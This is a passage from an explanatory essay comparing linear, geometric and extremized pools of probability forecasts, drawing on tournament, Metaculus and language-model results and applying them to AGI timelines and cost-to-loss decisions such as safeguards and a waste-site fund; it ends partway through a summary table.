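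The choice between a linear and a geometric pool would greatly change the later dates in these two groups' combined forecast. Suppose we model each group's forecast for the displacement of humans as a constant hazard rate from 2023 that matches the group's median date. With only two forecasts, the two pools always reach 50% on the same date, which here is 2094. But the geometric pool reaches 80% in about 2157, and the linear pool not until about 2587.

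## What forecasting tournaments show about pooling

One way to choose between pools is to test each on many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Researchers have done this several times, mostly with questions about politics and economics that had clear answers within months.

### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the best-known of these tournaments for four years from 2011. Teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining probability forecasts of world events. A typical question, posed on September 1, 2011, was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of the year. (It did not.)

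The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. Each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year.

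Martin (2026) notes in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* that the project was more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Its edge was about 30%, but that figure compares the project's best pool of survey forecasts with a prediction market among the analysts. The project also ran its own prediction market with similar volunteers, and that market was about as accurate as the analysts' market. Part of the 30% therefore probably came from the pooling method rather than the people.

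### Scores for each pool

Satopää and colleagues first tested their logit aggregator, which extremizes the geometric pool, on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 events. It had the best Brier score of the methods they compared. Without extremizing, the geometric pool still beat the linear pool and the median. Jaime Sevilla, who defends averaging log odds, looked at the extremizing factors that fit these data best and suggested 2.5 as a rule of thumb. But he later complained that the team had chosen its factor with hindsight. A factor fitted to known outcomes can't do worse on them than no extremizing, because the options include a factor of 1, which leaves the pool unchanged.

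A companion study avoids this objection. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (2014), Satopää, Jensen and colleagues used forecasts from 2,365 people on 166 questions from the same project. They divided the questions into ten sets, fitted each method on nine and scored it on the tenth, repeating this until each set had been used once for scoring. The table gives the average Brier scores, first with every day weighted equally and then with every question weighted equally.

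| Method | By day | By question |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| Linear pool, moved outward by a learned curve | 0.104 | 0.091 |
| Geometric pool with learned factors | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Smoothed log odds, no extremizing | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Smoothed log odds, with a learned factor | 0.096 | 0.082 |

The last two methods treat each day's forecasts as noisy readings of log odds that drift over time. Even without extremizing, this approach slightly beat both of the simpler pools with learned corrections, which were overconfident on new questions. Learning an extremizing factor improved its score from 0.100 to 0.096. Most of its advantage over the linear pool thus came before extremizing, though some of that may come from the smoothing rather than from log odds. Scores varied widely between questions, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 mean little.

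The forecasters rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. Forecasters at every level were underconfident as a group, but the underconfidence tended to shrink as expertise rose. Only about one rating in ten was a 4 or 5, so a factor fitted to this crowd may be too high for a panel of specialists.

### What averaging corrects

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues examined why pooling helped. Their model divides forecasters' errors into bias (a systematic tilt), noise (random variation unrelated to the outcome) and missing information. They fitted the model to the project's forecasts and outcomes, then estimated how much each pool gained or lost through each of the three.

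Averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the outcome, averaging probabilities reduced noise enough to improve the expected Brier score by about 0.07. It also lost information and added bias (a pull toward 50%), which worsened the score by about 0.02, so the net gain was about 0.05. Enlarging the crowd from 5 people to 75 reduced noise a little further but did not remove this bias.

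Averaging probits, which behave much like log odds, reduced noise with almost none of these losses. This is good evidence for averaging log odds rather than probabilities when forecasters are noisy. Trimming the most extreme answers also removed most of the bias, but Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much to trim when there is only one set of forecasts.

For superforecasters, the differences between pooling methods were small and not statistically significant. Forecasts from members of ordinary teams were also less noisy than those from people working alone, so averaging had less noise to remove. A Bayesian method in the study extremizes when it estimates that people hold different information. It did worse than plain probit averaging when nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team, because it treated some of their remaining noise as private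 information.

At longer horizons, about two months before the outcome, forecasters had little separate information to combine. For example, few people had inside knowledge of how the Syrian civil war would end when it began in 2011. Extremizing, which moves the pooled forecast away from 50%, still helped at these horizons, but mainly by correcting the forecasters' shared tendency to stay too close to 50% rather than by combining their separate evidence.

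### Markets, polls and weights

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the pooled probability. In the project's second year, its markets improved on individual forecasts more than any pool that didn't use past performance data. They were especially good at revealing information that only some traders had.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared the project's markets with its polls in 2017. The markets beat a plain average of the poll forecasts. The polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had good records and updated often, and then moved the combined probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

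Martin applied a version of this recipe to 303 questions from the project, with forecasts made between 1 and 549 days ahead. This version keeps the most recent 72% of forecasts on each question. It then scales each forecaster's past accuracy and frequency of updating from 0.1 to 1 and multiplies the two to get a weight, so one person can count up to 100 times as much as another. Finally, it extremizes the weighted average by a factor of 1.5. The recipe alone was the most accurate, although Martin had expected a machine-learning model that used its output along with other data to do better.

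This is evidence for the recipe as a whole but not for the factor of 1.5. Martin measured accuracy by how often a method gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Raising all the pooled odds to the same power doesn't change their order, so a factor of 1 or 3 would have scored the same. The recipe also came from earlier work on the same tournament, so the test isn't fully independent.

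### The Metaculus comparison

A commenter who replied to Sevilla's case for the geometric pool compared the methods on about 850 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions. The median question had 78 forecasters. The commenter included each pool twice, once with more weight on recent forecasts and once with equal weights.

| Pool | Brier, recent favored | Log, recent favored | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
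|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric, factor 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Linear | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric pool beat the linear pool by 0.006 on the Brier score when recent forecasts were given more weight in both. Someone who knew the right probability for every question would lose about 0.006 by misstating each one by 8 percentage points. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the geometric pool's score by 0.014, more than twice the difference between the pools. The commenter concluded that weighting mattered much more than the choice of pool.

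Results from the Good Judgment data differ somewhat. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that recalibrating the pooled forecast, which mostly meant extremizing it, did about as well on its own as any combination of recalibration with weights for recency or skill. The results may differ because one crowd was better calibrated than the other, and recalibration can do little for a crowd that is already well calibrated.

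A later comparison on Metaculus's 330 most recent questions supports this explanation. The geometric pool scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the linear pool 0.094. The site's forecasters had become better calibrated, and the geometric pool's lead had shrunk from 0.006 to 0.004 over the linear pool and to about 0.001 over the median.

On Metaculus, the geometric pool won on both the Brier and log scores, so the choice of score can't fully explain its win. Eric Neyman, who co-wrote the rule that sets an extremizing factor from the number of experts, points out that each pool suits a different score. Suppose one expert says 10% and another 50%. Their linear pool, 30%, improves the Brier score by 0.04 over picking an expert at random, whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast can guarantee more. For the log score, the geometric pool of 25% gives the best guarantee, an improvement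 of 0.11 either way.

Alex Mennen, who argues for averaging probabilities, offered another explanation. Averaging log odds usually gives more extreme forecasts than averaging probabilities, so it would look better whenever the forecasters were underconfident. If so, a linear pool with the right amount of extremizing should do just as well. Sevilla tested this by trying extremizing factors from 1 to 3 on both pools. With the best factor for each, their Brier scores were identical, so Mennen seems to have been right about that score. The geometric pool still did better on the log score, where very confident forecasts matter most. Sevilla chose both factors with hindsight, so neither result shows how the pools would do on new questions.

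### Factors of 1.5 and 2.5

On the Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts favored, an extremizing factor of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score but made the log score clearly worse. Suppose the geometric pool gives 90%. A factor of 2.5 turns this into 99.6%, which improves the log score by 0.10 if the event happens and worsens it by 3.2 if it doesn't. The change improves the log score on average only if events given 90% happen more than 97% of the time. With a factor of 1.5, the forecast becomes 96.4% and the required frequency is 94%. A large factor can therefore improve the score on most questions but worsen the overall score because of a few bad misses.

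At Neyman's suggestion, Sevilla tried an extremizing factor of 1.5 instead of 2.5. It outperformed the other pools on recent Metaculus questions, which restored Sevilla's confidence in extremizing. The commenter was unconvinced. By Metaculus's own measure, its community had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since. Some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, but the same factor may not improve future ones. Forecasters on the site can also see each other's forecasts, so there is less private evidence for extremizing to recover.

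Sevilla then proposed choosing the factor that would have worked best on the last 100 questions, and was about 70% confident that this would beat the plain geometric pool on the next 100. The commenter tested this rule on past questions and found that the two methods performed almost identically on the latest 200 or so. Sevilla now recommends no fixed factor, and advises people to study which factors would have worked well on the same community's past questions.

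### Pools of language models

Language models have made it much easier to test pools because they can answer hundreds of questions quickly. Tests with these models have shown that the ranking from the human tournaments can reverse.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Manifold. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, so none could have memorized the answers. The linear pool scored 0.313 (lower is better), the median 0.343, and the geometric pool was worse still. All three did worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The linear pool had an advantage because it stayed closest to 50%, which helps when forecasters are this overconfident but hurt in the Good Judgment Project, where the crowd was underconfident.

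A logistic regression trained on 160 earlier questions scored 0.241 and gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights. The size of a model's weight was almost unrelated to its accuracy. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. They formed 1,121 pairs that excluded the best single model in their comparison group, then counted how many pairs matched or beat that model.

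| Pool of two models | Pairs that matched or beat the best model |
|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 70 (6%) |
| Geometric, equal weights | 52 (5%) |
| Linear, learned weights | 315 (28%) |
| Geometric, learned weights | 84 (7%) |

With equal weights, the two pools were about equally good. Learned weights helped the linear pool far more, possibly because its weights did not have to add up to one. Weights that add up to 0.8, for example, lower every forecast, which would help if the models tend to overestimate how often things happen. The learned geometric pool could only move forecasts toward or away from 50%. Peng and colleagues divided the questions at random between training and testing, so the weights may be less reliable for new kinds of questions.

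Combining more than two models helped little. With learned linear weights, at least one pair matched the best model in 11 of 16 groups, compared with 12 groups for sets of three and 11 for sets of four or five.

When the forecasts all come from one system, the type of average hardly matters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a language-model forecasting system, combined ten forecasts per question. The mean scored 0.1140, and a mean that excluded the highest and lowest forecasts scored 0.1142. Both were much better than a single forecast. The larger improvement over the plain mean came from having another AI agent investigate and try to resolve the disagreements among the ten forecasts.

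### Scores on AI questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which preceded the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, is the tournament most closely related to AI timelines and had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that have been scored so far.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, but it did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The individual forecasters did not even beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. Both rules were harder to beat than usual because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

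Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks, and nearly everyone underestimated progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and domain experts gave 24.6%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, the figures were 7.2% and 25%.

Extremizing can make a shared error like this much worse. Take the two groups' forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Treated as two forecasters, the groups produce these pools:

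| Pool | Probability | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.5% | 2.9 |
| Geometric | 4.5% | 3.1 |
| Geometric, factor 1.5 | 1.0% | 4.6 |
| Geometric, factor 2.5 | 0.05% | 7.6 |

This was the most surprising of the four AI results, so it exaggerates the harm from extremizing. But extremizing would have made the other three forecasts worse too, because both groups gave the actual outcome a probability below 50% on each of the four benchmarks.

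The forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting the AI forecasts to correct for the error on the climate questions would have made them worse.

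The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually provide a much better test. Its surveys are due to continue through 2028 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), so it should build up a record of settled questions on AI alone.

### From tournament questions to AGI dates

The tournament questions were mostly about events a few months away. In the study of 166 questions, the median question was open for 72 days, and the longest forecasts in Martin's data covered only 549 days. Over 549 days, the three forecasters with median waits of 10, 50 and 500 years would give AGI chances of 9.9%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The linear pool would be 4.1% and the geometric pool 1.7%. If AGI did not arrive in that time, the pools' Brier scores would be 0.0016 and 0.0003, a difference that would be very hard to detect. By year 100 the same pools are 26 percentage points apart, and there has been no tournament test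 of them over a period close to that long.

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates, while these tournaments scored single probabilities. Their results favor averaging log odds for individual yes-or-no questions, but they can't show whether to build a timeline by pooling probabilities date by date or by pooling densities. This choice moves the geometric pool's median from 44 years to 25.

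Satopää, Jensen and colleagues also changed forecasts of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% before scoring. All 166 questions had at least one forecast of each kind. The researchers report that the exact replacement values made little difference, which is plausible with hundreds of forecasters per question, but with only three the effect is large. The project recorded forecasts only to the nearest percentage point, so the 500-year forecaster's 0.2% would have been rounded to 0% and then changed to 1%. That alone raises the geometric pool over 549 days from 1.7% to 2.8%. The tournaments therefore provide little evidence about very small probabilities, where the linear and geometric pools differ most.

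There are no settled questions about AGI to use for fitting a factor or a set of weights. Borrowing a factor from another subject is risky, because the right one depends on how confident the forecasters are. The right factor changed within a few years on Metaculus, and the language models in Douven's study needed a correction in the opposite direction. Weights based on past accuracy don't transfer easily either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would not clearly have favored either side. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider tournaments as a whole poorly suited to questions with extreme stakes and slow feedback.

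It is only partly true that tournament forecasters disagree less than AI experts do. Every question drew answers of both 0% and 100%, so some forecasters disagreed as much as possible, though a few such answers have little influence in a large crowd. The choice of pool matters much less when most forecasts are moderate. In Sevilla's simulations, the linear and geometric pools usually differed by no more than 3 percentage points if individual forecasts mostly fell between 10% and 90%. The causes of disagreement also differ. Noise seems to explain most of the disagreement among superforecasters, while people who expect AGI in 10 years and people who expect it in 500 may well hold different models of the world. The advantage of averaging log odds over averaging probabilities is therefore likely to carry over to the noisy part of the disagreement about AGI, but the tournaments don't show how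 to combine rival models.

The benefit of averaging depends much less on these details. It came mainly from canceling noise, it appeared in crowds of volunteers, experts and language models, and pooling a handful of forecasters was enough to get most of it. The preference for recent forecasts should also apply to AI timelines. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates substantially in under three months during 2026, so a pool that weights the 2023 survey the same as this autumn's forecasts includes many answers that respondents have probably abandoned.

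## Choosing a method for a decision

Forecasting tournaments reward accurate probabilities. A ministry deciding whether to pay for a safeguard must also consider its cost and what it would prevent, so the combined forecast with the best score is not necessarily the best one to act on.

### Averaging what each expert thinks an option is worth

Suppose an option is worth u if AGI arrives by some date and v if it does not. An expert who gives AGI a probability of pᵢ expects the option to be worth pᵢu + (1 − pᵢ)v. The average over n experts is

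(1/n) Σ [pᵢu + (1 − pᵢ)v] = p̄u + (1 − p̄)v,

where p̄ is the average of the experts' probabilities, which is the linear pool. Someone who asks each expert what every option is worth, and averages the answers, will therefore make the same choice as someone who uses the linear pool. This also holds when the value depends on the exact year of arrival, provided one pools the experts' probabilities for every year.

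The equality requires everyone to agree on u and v. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 50% chance and thinks a safeguard would then save $2 million, while another gives it 10% and thinks the safeguard would save $10 million. Each values the safeguard at $1 million, but multiplying their average probability (30%) by their average saving ($6 million) gives $1.8 million.

The equality also does not show that averaging is right. When experts have independent evidence rather than rival models, averaging their expected values is the same mistake as averaging their probabilities.

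### A prize and a lifespan

Toby Ord gave an example in which the linear and geometric pools lead to different choices. One option is worth 10 for certain. The other is worth 500 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. Their linear pool is 5.05%, which gives the gamble an expected value of about 25, so one should take it. Their geometric pool is 1.0%, which lowers the expected value to about 5, so one should refuse.

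If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the linear pool hardly changes, but the geometric pool falls to about one in 95,000. Ord thought it was crazy that the gamble would then not be worth taking even for a prize of 500,000, when one of the two experts values it at 50,000.

One reader replied that good forecasters almost never disagree so much, and that someone willing to bet at such extreme odds probably knows something. Ord answered that scientific experts often do report such extreme probabilities, because they calculate a number such as 10⁻¹² from a model without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. The same concern applies to AI timelines, where some of the most extreme probabilities in the AI Impacts data came from curve-fitting.

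The linear pool can also give badly wrong estimates in such cases. In another of Ord's examples, two surveyors put the chance that a rented house will collapse tonight at 50% and 0.00000000001%, and Ord would not stay there. Another reader objected that the linear pool of 25% is absurd for nearly any house still standing, and that it is more sensible to distrust both surveyors and start from how often houses collapse.

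Ord also gave an example that seems to count against the linear pool. Two experts put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, and what matters is how long it lasts. The linear pool, which averages the two chances, gives 5.05% a year, or an expected lifespan of about 20 years. The geometric pool gives about 1% a year, or roughly 100 years. Ord found this more sensible, but preferred to average the two expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which gives 505 years.

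The linear pool also gives 505 years if applied to the experts' probabilities for every possible lifespan instead of their yearly chances. The 5.05% figure is correct only for the first year, because the pooled yearly chance then falls, as it does for the three forecasters. It is 1.2% after 20 years and 0.15% after 50. Pooling whole distributions also changes the geometric pool's answer from 100 years to under 40 with the date-by-date version and about 19 with the density version.

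The lifespan example is therefore an argument against averaging yearly rates, and the same error can affect AI timelines. Averaging the three forecasters' yearly chances of AGI gives a median wait of 25 years, but the linear pool of their curves gives 47. A comment under *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests averaging on the scale on which the thing you care about is linear, a rule of thumb that covers both of Ord's examples. That scale is probability for the prize and years for the institution.

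### Sevilla's replies

Jaime Sevilla replied that the experts in the prize example seem to have radically different assumptions. Sevilla's rule of thumb is to use the linear pool in such cases.

For the institution, Sevilla denied that the pooled forecast's expected lifespan should equal the average of the experts' expected lifespans. An expected value leaves out the rest of an expert's distribution, such as its spread, which a good pool might use. Sevilla suggested testing instead whether pooling two yearly rates gives the same result as pooling the two constant-rate curves they imply. Sevilla found that the geometric pool fails this test and considered that a strong argument against it. But the linear pool also fails, because its hazard rate isn't constant.

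Sevilla also argued that the use of a forecast should not affect how one pools it. This is true of the ideal pool, which is the probability of the event given everything the experts said, and is the same whatever it is used for. But calculating it would require knowing how likely the experts were to give these forecasts if AGI were coming by a certain date, and how likely if it were not. Nobody knows this, so people have to use approximations, and they can reasonably choose one whose likely errors would do little harm in the decision they face.

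### Why each score has its own pool

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) explains why the linear pool guarantees the largest improvement over copying a random expert when forecasts are judged by the Brier score, and why the geometric pool does so under the log score. The scores for the earlier case, in which two experts say 10% and 50%, are shown below. Lower scores are better.

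| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, event doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert (average score) | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Linear pool, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Geometric pool, 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

The geometric pool is less reliable on the Brier score, where it does worse than a random expert if the event happens. The linear pool is less reliable on the log score, where it improves by 0.29 if the event happens but by only 0.04 if it doesn't.

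Neyman and Roughgarden's method for combining forecasts depends on how the forecasts are scored. Each forecast has two possible scores, depending on whether the event happens, and they choose the forecast for which the difference between the two equals the average of the experts' differences. That forecast improves on the experts' average score by the same amount whatever happens, and they prove that no other forecast guarantees as much. Under the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, where p is the forecast probability, so the method averages probabilities. Under the log score, the difference is the log odds with the sign reversed, so the method averages log odds.

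They describe the choice of score as a value judgment about how much the difference between, say, 1% and 0.1% matters, and they think the same judgment should guide the choice of pool.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that people with a lot at stake in small probabilities should average the experts' probabilities rather than use the geometric pool. If the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters to a decision, the stakes must be high, so the possibility that the expert who says 1% is right should matter more than exactly how small the other expert's number is.

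Neyman and Roughgarden's result also concerns a guarantee relative to copying a random expert, which is different from maximizing expected payoff. A minister's payoffs also rarely resemble either score. Suppose protection costs a fraction c of the loss it prevents, so it is worth buying when the probability of that loss exceeds c. Adding up the losses from wrong decisions over every c from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives half the Brier score. Weighting each c by 1/[c(1 − c)] gives the log score, which therefore puts much more emphasis on very cheap and very expensive protection. An agency that publishes forecasts for many unknown users might choose a score, and a pool, on this basis. Someone facing one decision with a known c only needs to know whether the probability is above c.

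### Two decisions

Suppose a safeguard costs C and prevents a loss of L if AGI arrives within 10 years, but is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the probability of AGI within 10 years is higher than C/L, the cost-to-loss ratio. The three forecasters, with median waits of 10, 50 and 500 years, put that probability at 50%, 13% and 1.4%.

The other decision concerns a nuclear waste site that will need inspecting in 500 years. If AGI has arrived by then, machines can do the work. If not, there will be trained human inspectors only if the operator sets up a fund for them now. The fund is worth its cost if the chance that AGI has not arrived by then is higher than the ratio of the fund's cost to the loss it would prevent, both in present value.

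The table gives the ratio at which the choice flips. Below it, one should pay, and above it, one should not.

| Pool | Safeguard for the next 10 years | Fund for year 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Density version of the geometric pool | 25% | one in 1.3 million |
| Linear pool | 21% | 17% |
| Median | 13% | 0.1% |
| Geometric pool | 11% | one in a million |
| Geometric pool, extremized by 1.5 around 50% | 4% | one in a billion |

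If the safeguard costs 15% of the loss, it is worth buying under the linear pool but not under the geometric pool. At 7%, it is worth buying under both, but not after extremizing. At 2% or 40%, the choice of pool makes no difference.

If the possible loss is $10 billion, the fund's operator should pay up to $1.7 billion under the linear pool but only about $9,500 under the geometric pool. The geometric figure depends on the 10-year forecaster's extrapolated near-certainty that AGI will have arrived. Capping each forecaster's probability at 99% raises the geometric pool's chance of no AGI from one in a million to 4.5%, so the operator should then pay up to about $450 million.

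The linear pool's 17% also depends almost entirely on the 500-year forecaster, without whom it would be 0.05%. Similarly, removing the 10-year forecaster lowers the linear pool for the safeguard from 21% to 7%. Anyone using the linear pool for decisions like these should therefore ask whether the forecaster who determines the answer deserves a third of the weight.

### Showing the disagreement

A report can publish the range of the experts' forecasts along with the pooled one, as Adamczewski recommends. Adamczewski also advises against reducing the AI Impacts survey to the year in which the pooled probability reaches 50%. For a very concise summary, Adamczewski suggests giving the dates when it reaches 20% and 80%.

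The range keeps readers from mistaking the pooled curve for a consensus, but it doesn't settle the decision. For 2048, the middle half of the survey's forecasts runs from 1% to 60%, which includes most of the cost-to-loss ratios at which the decision is hard. The range also leaves out the top and bottom quarters of respondents, and extreme forecasts had the most influence on both of the decisions above.

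### Sets of probabilities

Another approach is to keep all the experts' probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it is better under each of them. In *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues propose a standard of this kind for groups. One allocation is better than another only if everyone affected prefers it and would still prefer it with any of the others' beliefs.

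Such a standard often gives no answer. For the three forecasters, the safeguard is clearly worth buying if it costs less than 1.4% of the loss and clearly not worth buying if it costs more than 50%, but the standard doesn't settle the cases in between. Sets of probabilities don't remove the difficulties of group choice either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even when everyone has the same set of probabilities, one version of the principle that a group should respect unanimity conflicts with respecting its members' tastes.

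Judging each option by its worst expected result over the set gives an answer in every case, but it lets the most alarming forecaster make every decision. The ministry would pay up to 50% of the loss for the 10-year safeguard, because of the 10-year forecaster, and up to 50% for the fund for year 500, because of the 500-year forecaster. If the two losses were equal and each measure cost 40% of one loss, the ministry would buy both, although none of the three forecasters would. Together the measures would cost 80% of one loss and, under the linear pool, prevent an expected 38% of one.

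The right probability may also lie outside the set. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013) that once we admit that each person may be wrong, it is hard to rule out that they all are. Experts and superforecasters have both been wrong about AI, giving low probabilities to benchmark results that then occurred.

### Policies that do tolerably under every forecast

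A cheaper safeguard can make the choice of pooling method unimportant. Suppose the loss is 100 and the full safeguard costs 10, while a partial safeguard costs 2 and prevents 70% of the loss. The table shows the expected total cost, including any remaining loss.

| Option | 10-year forecaster | 50-year forecaster | 500-year forecaster | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50 | 12.9 | 1.4 | 21.4 | 11.3 |
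| Partial safeguard | 17 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Full safeguard | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The partial safeguard has the lowest expected loss under both pools, even after extremizing the geometric pool by a factor of 1.5. Only the 50-year forecaster would choose it, but its expected loss is never more than 7 above the best option's under anyone's forecast. That gap can be as large as 8.6 for the full safeguard and 40 for going without a safeguard.

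If one forecaster turns out to be right, a ministry that uses this approach will do worse than one that trusted that forecaster from the start. The approach also depends on finding a cheap measure that prevents most of the loss. If the partial safeguard prevented only 20% of the loss, its expected cost would be 19 under the linear pool, and the full safeguard would be better.

### Waiting for information

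A single pooled probability doesn't show how much a decision maker could gain by learning more. Suppose the full safeguard costs 15 instead of 10, there is no partial one, and each forecaster has a one-third chance of being right. Under the linear pool, the ministry should buy the safeguard for 15. If a study could first reveal which forecaster is right, the ministry would buy only if it was the 10-year forecaster. Its expected cost would be the average of 15, 12.9 and 1.4, or 9.8, so the study would be worth up to 5.2. If all three forecasters had said 21%, the linear pool would be the same, but the study would be worth nothing.

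Sevilla reached a similar conclusion in the exchange with Ord. He thought the spread of the forecasts matters when people can still get more information, and that otherwise they should act on the single best estimate.

If the ministry waits a year to buy the safeguard, it faces an expected loss of 2.7, because the linear pool gives a 2.7% chance that AGI arrives in that year. The ministry would also learn very little from a year without AGI, which would lower the 10-year forecaster's weight only from 33% to 32%. Waiting therefore makes sense only if better evidence is coming, and such evidence can be hard to find. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, learning the answer to one of the most informative questions would have reduced the expected disagreement by only about 5%.

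Long commitments are different because people can often divide them into stages. The waste site's operator could pay for 50 years of training and then decide again. If AGI had not arrived by then, the linear pool's chance of no AGI by year 500 would have risen from 17% to 34%, and the case for the fund would be stronger. The drawback is that later decision makers might neglect it.

### Experts who agree for incompatible reasons

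Pooling forecasts may still be necessary when all the experts recommend the same option. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement can be worthless. The *Pareto principle* holds that if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should too. In Mongin's example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. Others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. At least one group is wrong about what the bridge will do, so Mongin concludes that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build it, though it gives no reason against building it either.

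Advisers on AI could agree in the same way. Suppose two of them recommend that a government build a large computing center. The first thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving soon, and values the center at 1 if AGI arrives soon and −2 if it doesn't. The second thinks the chance is 10%, and values the center at −2 if AGI arrives soon and 1 if it doesn't. Each expects the center to be worth 0.7. But if the government averages their probabilities and values, it gets a 50% chance of AGI arriving soon and a value of −0.5 whether it does or not, so the center looks like a bad idea.

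*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is at least 85% sure of winning. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler cite a similar case from Howard Raiffa, in which every expert prefers one option but the averaged probabilities and values favor another. Raiffa thought one should follow the averages.

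Earlier theorems showed that when people differ in both beliefs and values, no reasonable way of combining them can always respect unanimous preferences. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the group to follow unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle) only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter for the options. They prove that the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of their values. This is a separate argument for the linear pool that covers cases where the experts disagree about payoffs.

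Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that a group following this rule would not stick to its own plans. In his version of the duel, the second gentleman may have a better weapon, and fighting has a value of −0.75 by the group's averaged figures. Everyone then learns that he does not. If the group updates its earlier pooled probabilities, fighting is worth 0.08 and the group should favor the duel, but if it pools the two men's updated probabilities, fighting is worth −0.19 and it should not. Dietrich proves that, under fairly weak conditions, a group can avoid such reversals only by averaging its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically.

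Like external Bayesianity, this matters mainly for a plan that a government will keep revising. Mennen's objection also applies to such a plan, because the geometric pool doesn't lower the weight of forecasters whose predictions have failed. Dietrich's rule also pools the probability of each separate possibility, which for timelines means the density version. A government that adopted it would pay up to 25% of the loss for the 10-year safeguard, which is more than it would pay under the linear pool.

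Experts can agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. In Dietrich's example, some people believe Brexit harms the British economy because they think government advisers said so and are honest, while others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and are mistaken. Two experts who both give AGI a 20% chance by 2040 could also have incompatible reasons, so it helps to ask for their reasons as well as their numbers.

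Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler offer a simple test for agreement on an option. Everyone must prefer it, and there must be a single probability that would justify that preference for all of them. The computing center fails because the first adviser's values support it only if the chance of AGI arriving soon is above two thirds, and the second's only if it is below one third. A deal between a venture investor and a founder who disagree about a start-up's prospects can pass, because sharing the risk may make sense to both at the same probability. The test requires knowing people's values but not their probabilities. Passing it is only weak evidence that the option is good, because any probability that works will do, however implausible.

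### Matching methods to purposes

Extremizing applies in fewer cases than the other main methods. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tentatively recommends extremizing around the historical rate at which similar questions resolve "yes" when there is convincing evidence that this rate is fairly constant. Metaculus's yes-or-no questions may meet that condition, but the arrival of AGI does not.

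| Purpose | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A single decision with agreed payoffs | Linear pool of whole curves | Any of the experts could have the right model, in proportion to their weights |
| Estimating how long something will last | Linear pool of whole distributions, not of yearly rates | The same, and the experts' long tails are believable |
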